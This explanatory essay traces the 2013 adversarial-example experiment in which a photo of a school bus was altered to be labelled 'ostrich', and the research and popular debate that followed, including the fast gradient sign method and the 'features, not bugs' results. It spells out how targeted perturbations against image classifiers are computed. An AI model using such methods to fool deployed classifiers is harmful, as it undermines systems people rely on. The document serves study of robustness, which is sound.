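# The school bus that a neural network labelled an ostrich

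## The 2013 experiment and its first explanations

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a machine-learning paper of December 2013 by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, includes a figure with three images side by side. The left image is a photograph of a school bus, which a neural network labelled correctly. The right image looks like the same photograph, but the network labelled it "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The middle image shows the difference between the two, magnified ten times to make it visible. It is a speckled grey pattern that doesn't resemble a bird. The seven researchers, from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, had computed this difference and added it to the photograph.

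They called such images adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018) says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper. It originally meant an input that someone has deliberately altered, by an amount too small to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The finding opened a large field of research, and the paper was runner-up for the first test-of-time award of the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. Outside the field, people came to cite the bus as proof that AI does not understand what it sees.

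### The classifier and its inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, in the form of a long row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three values, the amounts of red, green and blue, so a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 pixel values. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

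The classifier in the bus figure was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had presented in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Sutskever was also one of the seven researchers on the bus experiment. Such a network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. AlexNet has about 60 million of these weights. Its last layer produces a score for each of 1,000 categories and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

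Its makers set those 60 million weights by training the network on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by people. For each photograph, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. AlexNet was a great advance on earlier systems, but on new photographs its first guess was still wrong 39.7% of the time, and the right label was missing from its top five guesses 18.9% of the time. The bus was one of the photographs it got right.

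### How the search worked

Szegedy and his co-authors kept the network's weights fixed and changed the photograph, the reverse of what happens in training.

Write x for the pixel values of the bus and f(x) for the label that the network returns. The experimenter first picks a target label l, here "ostrich", and then looks for the smallest set of changes r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

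The set of changes r is called the perturbation. Its size |r| is its ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1 ensures that the result is still an image a screen can show.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note when they restate it. One can see part of the reason by imagining the search. A label is all or nothing, so a slight change to one pixel nearly always leaves "school bus" standing and gives no hint about which way to go next. The loss gives such hints. For every pixel value one can calculate whether raising it a little makes "ostrich" slightly more probable or slightly less. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of two terms,

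c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

again with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The term c|r| grows with the size of the perturbation. The loss is high as long as the network gives "ostrich" a low probability. The number c sets the exchange rate between them: if c is very large the best choice is to leave the photograph alone, and if c is close to zero the size of the change hardly matters. So the researchers ran the minimisation with different values of c, looking for the smallest perturbation that still produced the target label. For the minimisation itself they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that moves downhill by following the slope of a function and an estimate of its curvature, while keeping each variable inside set limits. The loss of a neural network has many separate valleys, so the routine finds a small perturbation without any guarantee that it is the smallest.

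The experimenters chose the ostrich label. AlexNet had no known tendency to confuse buses with large birds, and every altered image in the figure received the same label, whatever it showed. Researchers now call this a targeted attack, a search for a perturbation that produces one wrong label chosen in advance. According to the figure's caption, the bus and the other examples were "strictly randomly chosen", with no selection afterwards.

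The 2013 paper gives no confidence score for the ostrich label, so any score quoted in a retelling must come from another source. *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the result on a later network, Inception, which gave "school bus" 95% confidence before the image was changed and "ostrich" over 98% afterwards.

The discovery seems to have been partly accidental. According to *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), notes on a lecture that Goodfellow gave at Stanford, Szegedy was trying to learn how a network worked by gradually turning a picture of one object into a picture of another. The network gave the picture the new label, but the picture had hardly changed. The account is second-hand, but it fits the method, which is a natural way to search for the picture of an ostrich closest to a given picture of a bus.

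How small was the change? The caption gives an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. For their experiments on handwritten digits the authors define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

distortion = √( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ),

where x′ is the altered image and n the number of pixel values. If the same definition holds for the photographs, which seems likely, then 0.006508 × 255 comes to about 1.7. A typical pixel value moved by less than two steps on a scale of 255. That is an average over 64 images, and the figure for the bus itself may have been somewhat higher or lower.

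### Noise of the same size

The paper's experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, provide the best evidence that AlexNet was not simply so fragile that any faint speckle would disrupt it. Each digit is a grey image of only 784 pixels (28 by 28), and a small network can learn to read the digits well. The researchers split the training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Each network made about 2% errors on new digits.

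The researchers then added random noise, drawing the change to each pixel from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06. The error rates were 2.2% to 2.6%, so the noise had almost no effect. Adversarial perturbations of about the same size caused a 100% error rate on the network the researchers had computed them for.

The search continues until it succeeds, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. The small size of the change it needed matters more. In another comparison, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, and the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly. An adversarial perturbation with a distortion of 0.063 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Size cannot explain this difference, but something about the direction of the change does, meaning the particular combination of pixel values that increase and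 decrease.

The more surprising result came when the researchers showed the altered digits to the other networks. Although each perturbation had been fitted to the weights of one network, the others misclassified between 5.1% and 26.2% of the digits. The highest rate came from two networks trained on the same half of the data. Perturbations scaled up to a distortion of 0.1 fooled networks trained on the other half up to 50% of the time. An adversarial example made for one model is said to transfer when it also fools another. At the original size, most of the altered digits did not transfer, but the error rates were at least double those produced by noise. This meant that the perturbations relied on something that separately trained networks had in common.

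The researchers also found adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which, unlike deep networks, have no intermediate layers and compute each label's score as a single weighted sum of the pixels. Similar attacks were already known in computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that two groups showed in 2004 and 2005 that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. Earlier in 2013, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had used a gradient search much like the one behind the bus to make a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Szegedy and his co-authors added the finding that the leading image classifier of the day would fail on ordinary photographs after a change that nobody could see.

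### Pockets

AlexNet did well on photographs it had not been trained on, so it had evidently learned something general. This made it hard to explain why almost every image it labelled correctly had a nearly identical counterpart that it labelled wrongly.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that are so improbable that a test set practically never contains an image from one, but so densely scattered that there is one close to virtually every image. They compared this to the rational numbers. A point picked at random on the number line has no chance of being a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of a network could magnify a small change in its input, and suggested that this magnification might be part of the explanation.

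*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, call the instability argument "not very persuasive" because it gives only an upper limit, which describes a network as a whole and not its behaviour near a particular image. David Choi, a member of the group, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of spaces with very many dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points in one label's region may be close to a border with another.

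### The linear explanation

A month later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also blamed high dimensions in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but proposed a much more definite mechanism. They rejected the idea of pockets, which two of them had supported in a paper a year before, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums.

A linear classifier can compute its score for "ostrich" as w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, the score rises most when every pixel value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every one with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each change raises the score a little, and none cancel out. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. Because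 ε does not depend on n, the rise grows in proportion to n.

Suppose there are 150,528 inputs, every weight has size 0.01 (a figure invented for convenience), and every pixel value changes by 0.0065, about the distortion in the bus figure. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0065, or about 9.8. Changes of the same size with random signs would look equally faint to a person, but most of their effects cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388, and comes to 388 × 0.01 × 0.0065, or about 0.025. Classifiers like AlexNet turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a rise of 9.8 multiplies the odds of "ostrich" by roughly 18,000 against a rival label whose score stays the same, while a rise of 0.025 multiplies them by 1.025.

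AlexNet is not a single weighted sum, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues reply that deep networks are close enough to one over short distances, and that this is deliberate: engineers choose components that behave in a nearly linear way because networks made of them are easier to train. The claim has a testable consequence. If the loss is nearly a straight slope around an image, no elaborate search is necessary, and a single step should do. They computed the slope of the loss J with respect to each pixel value, kept only its sign, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the loss worse:

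η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. They named this the fast gradient sign method, and it worked. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, which is quite visible but leaves the digits readable, it drove a linear classifier to 99.9% errors and a deeper network to 89.4%.

Their demonstration picture is nearly as famous as the bus. The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one step with ε at 0.007, "gibbon" with 99.3%. The step was meant only to move the image away from "panda", so the new label could have been anything else, whereas the bus had been altered specifically to be labelled an ostrich. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was so small that it existed only in the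 high-precision numbers that went into the network, and that rounding to the 256 levels of the published image erased it.

The linear account also explains better than the pockets account why adversarial images transfer between networks. If these images sat at isolated points, there would be no reason for separately trained networks to share them. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the adversarial direction, the wrong label persisted over a long, continuous range, so an attacker needs only the right direction and a large enough step. Two networks with similar weights will share such directions. The researchers checked this by making adversarial digits for a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the other model, which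 is much less linear because it responds only to inputs close to particular stored points.

This is good evidence that near-linearity is a large part of the cause. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" claims no more than that, since some of the mistakes and some of the transfer did not fit. The explanation also suggested a remedy, adversarial training, in which a network learns from new adversarial examples made against it throughout training. This reduced the error rate on digits altered by the fast method from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

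The paper explains only briefly why networks trained on different data arrive at similar weights: learning algorithms generalise, so they find much the same thing in different samples. Researchers later investigated what that thing is in their work on "non-robust features".

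## How the picture became evidence that AI is brittle

Szegedy and his co-authors presented the bus as a puzzle about how networks divide up the space of possible images. Over the next few years, journalists and critics of AI used it in a broader argument about whether such systems understand anything. They usually called the fault brittleness, meaning that a system does well on ordinary inputs but fails after a change that should not matter. The philosopher Cameron Buckner writes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that these findings curbed many researchers' enthusiasm for deep networks because they suggested an intelligence that was "alien" and "brittle".

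An early popular account, Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, dates from late March 2016 at the earliest, since it discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that appeared and went wrong that month. The article opens with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s whose owner believed it could do arithmetic. The psychologist Carl Stumpf found that Hans tapped his hoof until the trainer and the crowd reacted. The article argues that most AI has likewise learned to give correct answers without understanding them, which makes it easy to deceive. Ian Goodfellow explains the deception as if speaking to the network, saying that when it is given a photo that is clearly of a school bus, "we make you think it's an ostrich".

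Researchers also used the bus as a stock example. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) mention it in the first sentence of their abstract for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, before asking whether people are prone to similar mistakes. Other writers chose a different row of the same 2013 figure, such as the dog labelled an ostrich in Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman*.

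### Three school buses

School buses feature in two other well-known experiments, and it is easy to confuse them with the ostrich.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with high confidence. They used a copy of AlexNet and a program that made random changes to an image, kept the new version if the network's confidence in any of the 1,000 categories beat the previous best, and repeated this for thousands of generations. When the program altered pixels independently, the results looked like television static. The median confidence across the categories was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories reached 99% or more. When it built images from formulas that tend to produce symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The most famous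 image contains no bus, only yellow and black stripes, but the network labelled it "school bus" with more than 99% confidence, according to Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015).

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Deciphering Adversarial Images*, call pictures like the stripes "fooling images" and pictures like the ostrich bus "perturbed images". The stripes reveal more about what a network looks for, because a school bus is yellow and black and one can see what the network responded to. Nguyen and colleagues also erased some of the repeated elements from their images and found that the network's confidence often fell a little, as if each copy had counted as extra evidence. A person would not become surer that a picture showed a fox because it contained many pairs of ears. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn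 small and medium-sized features of objects rather than their overall structure.

The other experiment used a realistic bus in an unusual position. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) showed Inception, a Google classifier, pictures of detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects, including a school bus. When the objects stood upright at moderate distances, Inception labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly. The researchers then rotated and moved the objects at random, and the median accuracy across the 30 objects dropped to 3.09%. They also took random poses that Inception had labelled correctly and varied one angle at a time. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees could change the label.

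Random positions were enough to cause failures in this experiment, without a carefully computed perturbation. The researchers found similar failures in real photographs from the internet, including one of an overturned bus. The 3.09% doesn't measure how well the network would do on roads, because random rotation produces upside-down buses as often as upright ones. A person might struggle with some of the views too, and Alcorn and colleagues call the task of classifying an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed".

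### Mitchell's argument

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, brought the ostrich to a general audience in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In *Ten Years Away*, a review for *Skeptic* magazine, Peter Kassan reproduces the picture of the bus, one of her examples, and reports her conclusion that image recognition programs are not learning what we think they are.

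The bus is only part of her case for this. According to SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to the book, adversarial examples come at the end of a chapter that first discusses failures that involve no attacker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* also retells one of these failures, in which a graduate student seemed to have trained a network to tell photographs with animals from photographs without them. The network had actually learned to detect blurred backgrounds, because photographers tend to focus on the animal.

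Mitchell had made the broader argument in a *New York Times* essay of November 2018, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which a journal reprinted the next year (Mitchell 2019). The title comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell writes that the lack of humanlike understanding "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". Her examples include a phone that transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man" and a program that translated a pig's pen as a writing pen. She cites the 2013 paper for the claim that minuscule changes can fool a vision system, but she doesn't mention a bus or an ostrich. In her slides for a talk from about the same time, *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, she also writes that AI can be unreliable and vulnerable "due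 to lack of human-like understanding".

Elsewhere, Mitchell is more careful about cause and effect. In a passage of the book that Kassan quotes, she asks whether a lack of humanlike understanding inevitably makes systems brittle, unreliable and vulnerable to attack, and answers, "No one knows the answer, and this fact should give us all pause." In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) says only that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of current systems. The article describes a workshop for thirty researchers that she organised with Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song in October 2018. The organisers asked participants in advance whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether one could defend against the attacks without giving machines humanlike understanding. Mitchell had therefore helped to raise the causal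 link as an open question a month before she stated it as a fact in the newspaper essay. The firmer wording may be due more to the newspaper format than to a change of mind.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, made a similar argument using other bus images. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with perhaps the first observation that deep networks are easy to spoof, but his school bus example is the yellow and black stripes that a network labelled a school bus. His later paper, *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), uses an overturned bus on a snowy road to illustrate what he calls "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

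### How the story changed

The science writer George Musser, in an endorsement of Mitchell's book, wrote that AI can beat people at chess but "will mistake a school bus for an ostrich". He left out that AlexNet labelled the original photograph correctly and gave the wrong answer only after researchers who knew all its weights computed a change to the image for that purpose. Goodfellow had acknowledged the researchers' role with the words "we make you". Mitchell's web page for the book still carries Musser's line, next to a newer press quotation that mentions ChatGPT.

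Kassan writes that AI programs identify such altered images "with great confidence", a detail that is not in the 2013 paper. Kassan repeats the words "great confidence" for the next images shown, which come from an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which high confidence scores are central. Later networks have labelled an altered bus "ostrich" with high confidence, but the figure in the 2013 paper does not show this. A book review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology embellishes the result in a similar way, saying that AI "confidently garbles" altered pictures, so that "a van or a puppy" becomes an ostrich.

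In *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a 2019 feature in *Nature*, the journalist Douglas Heaven changes other details of the story. He writes that Szegedy's team could, for example, make a network label an image of a lion as a library "by altering a few pixels". The published method changes a great many pixels very slightly, and the network labelled every altered photograph in the bus figure an ostrich. Nguyen and colleagues use the lion and the library in their abstract to illustrate the 2013 result, and Heaven may have taken them from there.

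The striped image has also changed in retelling. In *Research Highlights How AI Sees*, a summary on Slashdot, anguyen8 writes that networks label television static a school bus with 99.99% confidence. In the paper's abstract, the network labels the static a lion.

Most of these slips do little harm. Musser's matters more because it makes a deliberately engineered failure sound like an everyday mistake.

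### Does the wrong label show a lack of understanding?

Two different quantities are at stake here. Let x be an ordinary photograph picked at random, y its correct label and f(x) the label the network gives it. Then

ordinary error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y,

worst-case error = the probability that some perturbation r, no larger than ε, makes f(x + r) ≠ y.

A photograph counts towards the worst-case error if the network mislabels even one slightly altered version of it, even when the network is right about the original and nearly every other version. AlexNet's ordinary error, counting only its first guess, was about 40%. Its worst-case error for changes just too small for a person to notice was probably close to 100%, since Szegedy and colleagues report that they always managed to find an adversarial example. Random noise of a similar size had almost no effect on their digit networks.

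Worst-case error matters a lot when somebody has a reason to attack, as with spam filters or face recognition, but it is a much weaker guide to how often a driverless car will misread a bus. Alcorn and colleagues called the chance of such specifically crafted pixels arising by themselves in the physical world "infinitesimal". Their overturned bus is better evidence for worrying about driverless cars, because real buses sometimes overturn.

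The argument from the picture to a lack of understanding can be set out like this:

1. A change that no person could see made the network relabel a school bus as an ostrich.
2. Anything that understood what a school bus is would give the same answer after such a change.
3. So the network does not understand what a school bus is.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first is an experimental result, so the dispute is about the second.

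In Heaven's feature, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives a reason to believe it. He says people still see a lion in the doctored image because their mental model of the animal is built on features such as ears, a tail and a mane, which lets them ignore incidental details. Knowing which features matter comes from "a deep understanding of the structure of the world". This plausibly explains why the change doesn't fool people, but it doesn't show that a network that is fooled lacks understanding, since the failure could have another cause.

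*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* suggests an explanation for the mistake. Training rewards a network for correctly labelling photographs like those in its collection. Even ten million images leave enormous gaps in the many-dimensional space of possible images, and training doesn't control how the network labels images in the small gap around each one. On this view, "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do", and the same weakness might affect any method that uses very many features.

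The second premise also depends on what "understand" means, and Mitchell's article on the workshop calls the term ill-defined. If the definition includes resistance to invisible changes, the argument shows only that the network lacks this resistance, which the experiment had already established. The workshop participants instead listed abilities that accompany understanding in people and animals, such as abstraction, models of cause and effect, and knowledge of one's own thinking. If understanding consists of these, the premise becomes a prediction that anything with such abilities will resist adversarial examples, and nobody had shown that. Resistance isn't sufficient for understanding, because a program that answers "school bus" to every image will never change its answer.

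The conclusion is still very likely true of AlexNet. Given a picture, it could only distribute probability over 1,000 labels, and it had no means of representing that buses carry children or need roads. But we can see this without the ostrich label, which gives no grounds for extending the conclusion from one 2012 classifier to "artificial intelligence" in general.

Mitchell's more modest conclusion, that networks may not be learning what we think they are, has much better support. High accuracy on a test set does not show that a model uses the cues people use. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a shortcut that works on one set works on the other. If the animals in both sets have blurred backgrounds, a network can pass the test by detecting blur. Mitchell told TechTalks in *The AI book every thinking human should read* (2020) that systems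 can often succeed on benchmarks by "distinguishing textures" when people wanted them to recognize objects.

Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found direct evidence of this. As Stuart Wolpert reports for the university, they tested a network called VGG-19 on 40 objects with misleading surfaces, and its first choice was correct for only five. Its first choice for a teapot was "golf ball", and "teapot" was not among its choices. Clever Hans is a good comparison for cases like these because he relied on a cue that accompanied the right answer, and Stumpf exposed him by taking the cue away.

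The bus is harder to fit into this pattern, because Szegedy and colleagues added something to the picture, shown as grey speckle in their 2013 figure. A person can recognise stripes, blur or the dimples of a golf ball once someone points them out, but nobody can tell by looking at the speckle what in it resembles an ostrich, or whether the network was responding to anything that real ostrich photographs contain.

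## The reply that adversarial examples are features, not bugs

Training a new network on images altered in this way can test whether the speckle contains anything ostrich-like, which people can't tell by looking at it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and their new networks learned to recognise unaltered photographs. The researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations can contain patterns that really go with the target label, and that networks are vulnerable because they have learned to use those patterns.

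The linear explanation of 2014 had shown how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. It did much less to explain why a network would have weights that respond to those particular changes, which the MIT group tried to answer.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They consider two labels, y = +1 and y = −1 (say, ostrich and school bus), and rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

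E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E is the average over images. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but the worst allowed changes turn its average agreement with the label negative.

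An example with invented numbers shows how a pattern can be both reliable and easy to reverse. Suppose a "neck score" averages +1 for ostriches and −1 for buses, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A "texture score" averages only +0.02 and −0.02, but its standard deviation is 0.01. If both follow bell curves, the sign of the neck score gives the right label about 84% of the time and the sign of the texture score about 98%. Under the definitions, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. If an adversary shifts either score by 0.04 toward the wrong class, the neck score's usefulness barely falls, to 0.68, while the texture score's falls to −0.89.

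Ilyas and colleagues analyse cases of this kind mathematically. If the two scores vary independently, the most accurate classifier multiplies each by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the neck a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 200. A typical ostrich then gets 1 × 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5. Lowering its texture score by 0.04 changes the total to −3 and the label to "school bus". The classifier is brittle because it is the best possible one for ordinary images, not because training went wrong. The researchers also prove that, in their model, adversarial training acts as if the measurements were noisier than they are, which reduces the classifier's reliance on the texture.

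### Training on images with the wrong labels

Whether real photographs contain such features is a question for experiment. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. Neither has a category for school buses, but the bus is a convenient way to follow the procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
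2. Take a training photograph of a bus and compute a small perturbation that makes this network label it "ostrich".
3. File the altered photograph under "ostrich", and do the same for every other training photograph with some target label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the limit on the perturbation corresponds to a distortion of about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the scale of 255, slightly more than in the bus figure. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, because plain pictures of buses are labelled as ostriches and nothing visible connects them with the label. Yet the new network did far better on real photographs than it would have if the perturbations exploited only a quirk of the original network. In that case it would have learned the quirk and failed on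 real photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed label swaps | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet.

The bottom row has the lowest scores but is the stronger evidence. With random targets, buses end up under every label about equally often, so the visible shape of a bus doesn't predict the label. With fixed swaps, every bus is labelled "ostrich" and every ostrich is given some other label. The shape of a bus then predicts "ostrich" perfectly in training, and a network that learns this will get real buses wrong. To label a real ostrich correctly, the network must have learned the faint pattern even though the bird's visible shape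 predicted a different label.

The researchers also checked how often the network trained on swapped CIFAR-10 labels followed the visible cue. It gave the swapped label to 16.2% of the test photographs and the true label to 43.7%. The result reversed when they computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images gave the swapped label 65.5% of the time and the true label 5.8%.

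### Filtering the data, and why attacks transfer

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training photographs should produce a more robust network without any change to the training method. Ilyas and colleagues tested this too. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training photograph in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. The resulting image should therefore contain only the features that this robust network uses.

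A network trained in the ordinary way on these images classified 85.4% of normal CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and 48.2% after an attack with perturbations of length up to 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs fell from 95.3% to 4.5% under the same attack. A network trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network scored only 0.8% under attack, so the rebuilding itself did not produce the robustness. Adversarial training did much better, with 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

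The account also explains transfer. Networks trained on separate samples of photographs will find many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that imitates one of these patterns should fool them all. To test this, the researchers trained five other network designs on images altered to fool one network, with each original label replaced according to a fixed rule. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

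### Some are bugs as well

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In the most direct challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method searches for a perturbation that makes one network give the target label while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, keep giving the correct one. A pattern that really went with the target label would push all eleven networks toward that label, so the search has to avoid such patterns.

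The attack worked on 98.6% of attempts, nearly as often as an ordinary one. But its adversarial examples made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-swap experiment with them. The new network scored 2.5% on true labels and 75.9% on swapped ones, having learned only what a person would see. With ordinary perturbations of the same maximum size, it scored 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on swapped ones. The score on true labels was still well above chance, but the network relied more on the visible cue, so whether a network favors faint patterns, as in the MIT experiment, depends on the kind of attack.

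Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The network was trained to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel value. The network was robust early in training, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 in each pixel value altered its answer on almost every test image.

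In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the random-label experiment. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and each perturbation nudges it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. Because the labels are random, the original values cancel out across the training set and the nudges remain. A network could learn "cat" from these traces of a visible feature. Using only robust features, a simple linear model trained on the random-label images reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same approach gave 6.8% on the fixed-swap images, which is below chance, so leakage cannot explain the result of the fixed-swap experiment.

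Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might merely be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, largely accepted this description but denied that it was an objection, because copying a feature helps on real photographs only if the feature is useful there. For example, a network that associates green with frogs will label a green picture of a horse "frog". A second network trained on such labels will also learn to associate green with frogs, and will label many real frogs correctly because frogs are often green.

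They also clarified that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. This thesis is narrower than their title suggests, and Nakkiran's experiments do not contradict it. The experiments even support the explanation of transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer also taught a new network almost nothing.

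### Mitchell's own test

Melanie Mitchell, whose book had made the ostrich bus widely known, later helped to investigate what non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon considered whether these features might respond to accidents of the data that have nothing to do with how the object looks to people, or to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. They called features of the second kind "entangled" with robust ones.

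They trained networks on altered images with random labels, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt to carry only the features used by another network. If that other network is robust, and robust and non-robust features are unrelated, accuracy should be at chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy ranged from 21% to 39%. The 39% came from images rebuilt from an ordinary network, which also uses many non-robust features, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds are entangled. For images rebuilt from robust networks, accuracy ranged from 21% to 23%.

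Even those scores might partly reflect the leakage that Goh had described. As a control, Springer and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on fixed label swaps, for which any reliance on robust features would lower the score. These networks scored only 11% to 14% on the robust CIFAR-10 images, but 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate, on a nine-category version of ImageNet. So there is some entanglement, though the CIFAR-10 evidence for it is weak.

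The idea also led researchers to predict that, if robust features are more widely shared between networks, attacks computed against a slightly robust network would transfer better. They did, and the improvement was very large for targeted attacks, which had hardly transferred at all when computed against an ordinary network. An ostrich perturbation might therefore contain fragments of what ostriches look like, too faint and scattered for a person to put together.

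### Real patterns or artefacts?

In the 2020 paper on adversarial examples and induction, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects the MIT result to a problem raised by Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits endlessly many generalisations, so we need some reason to project one of them into the future rather than another. If networks predict well from features that people cannot perceive, we have to decide whether those features are properties of the world or artefacts of the network. Buckner compares such artefacts to a lens flare, which is produced by the camera but can still be a good clue that the sun was in front of the camera. A feature can therefore predict well without being a real property of ostriches, and Buckner calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

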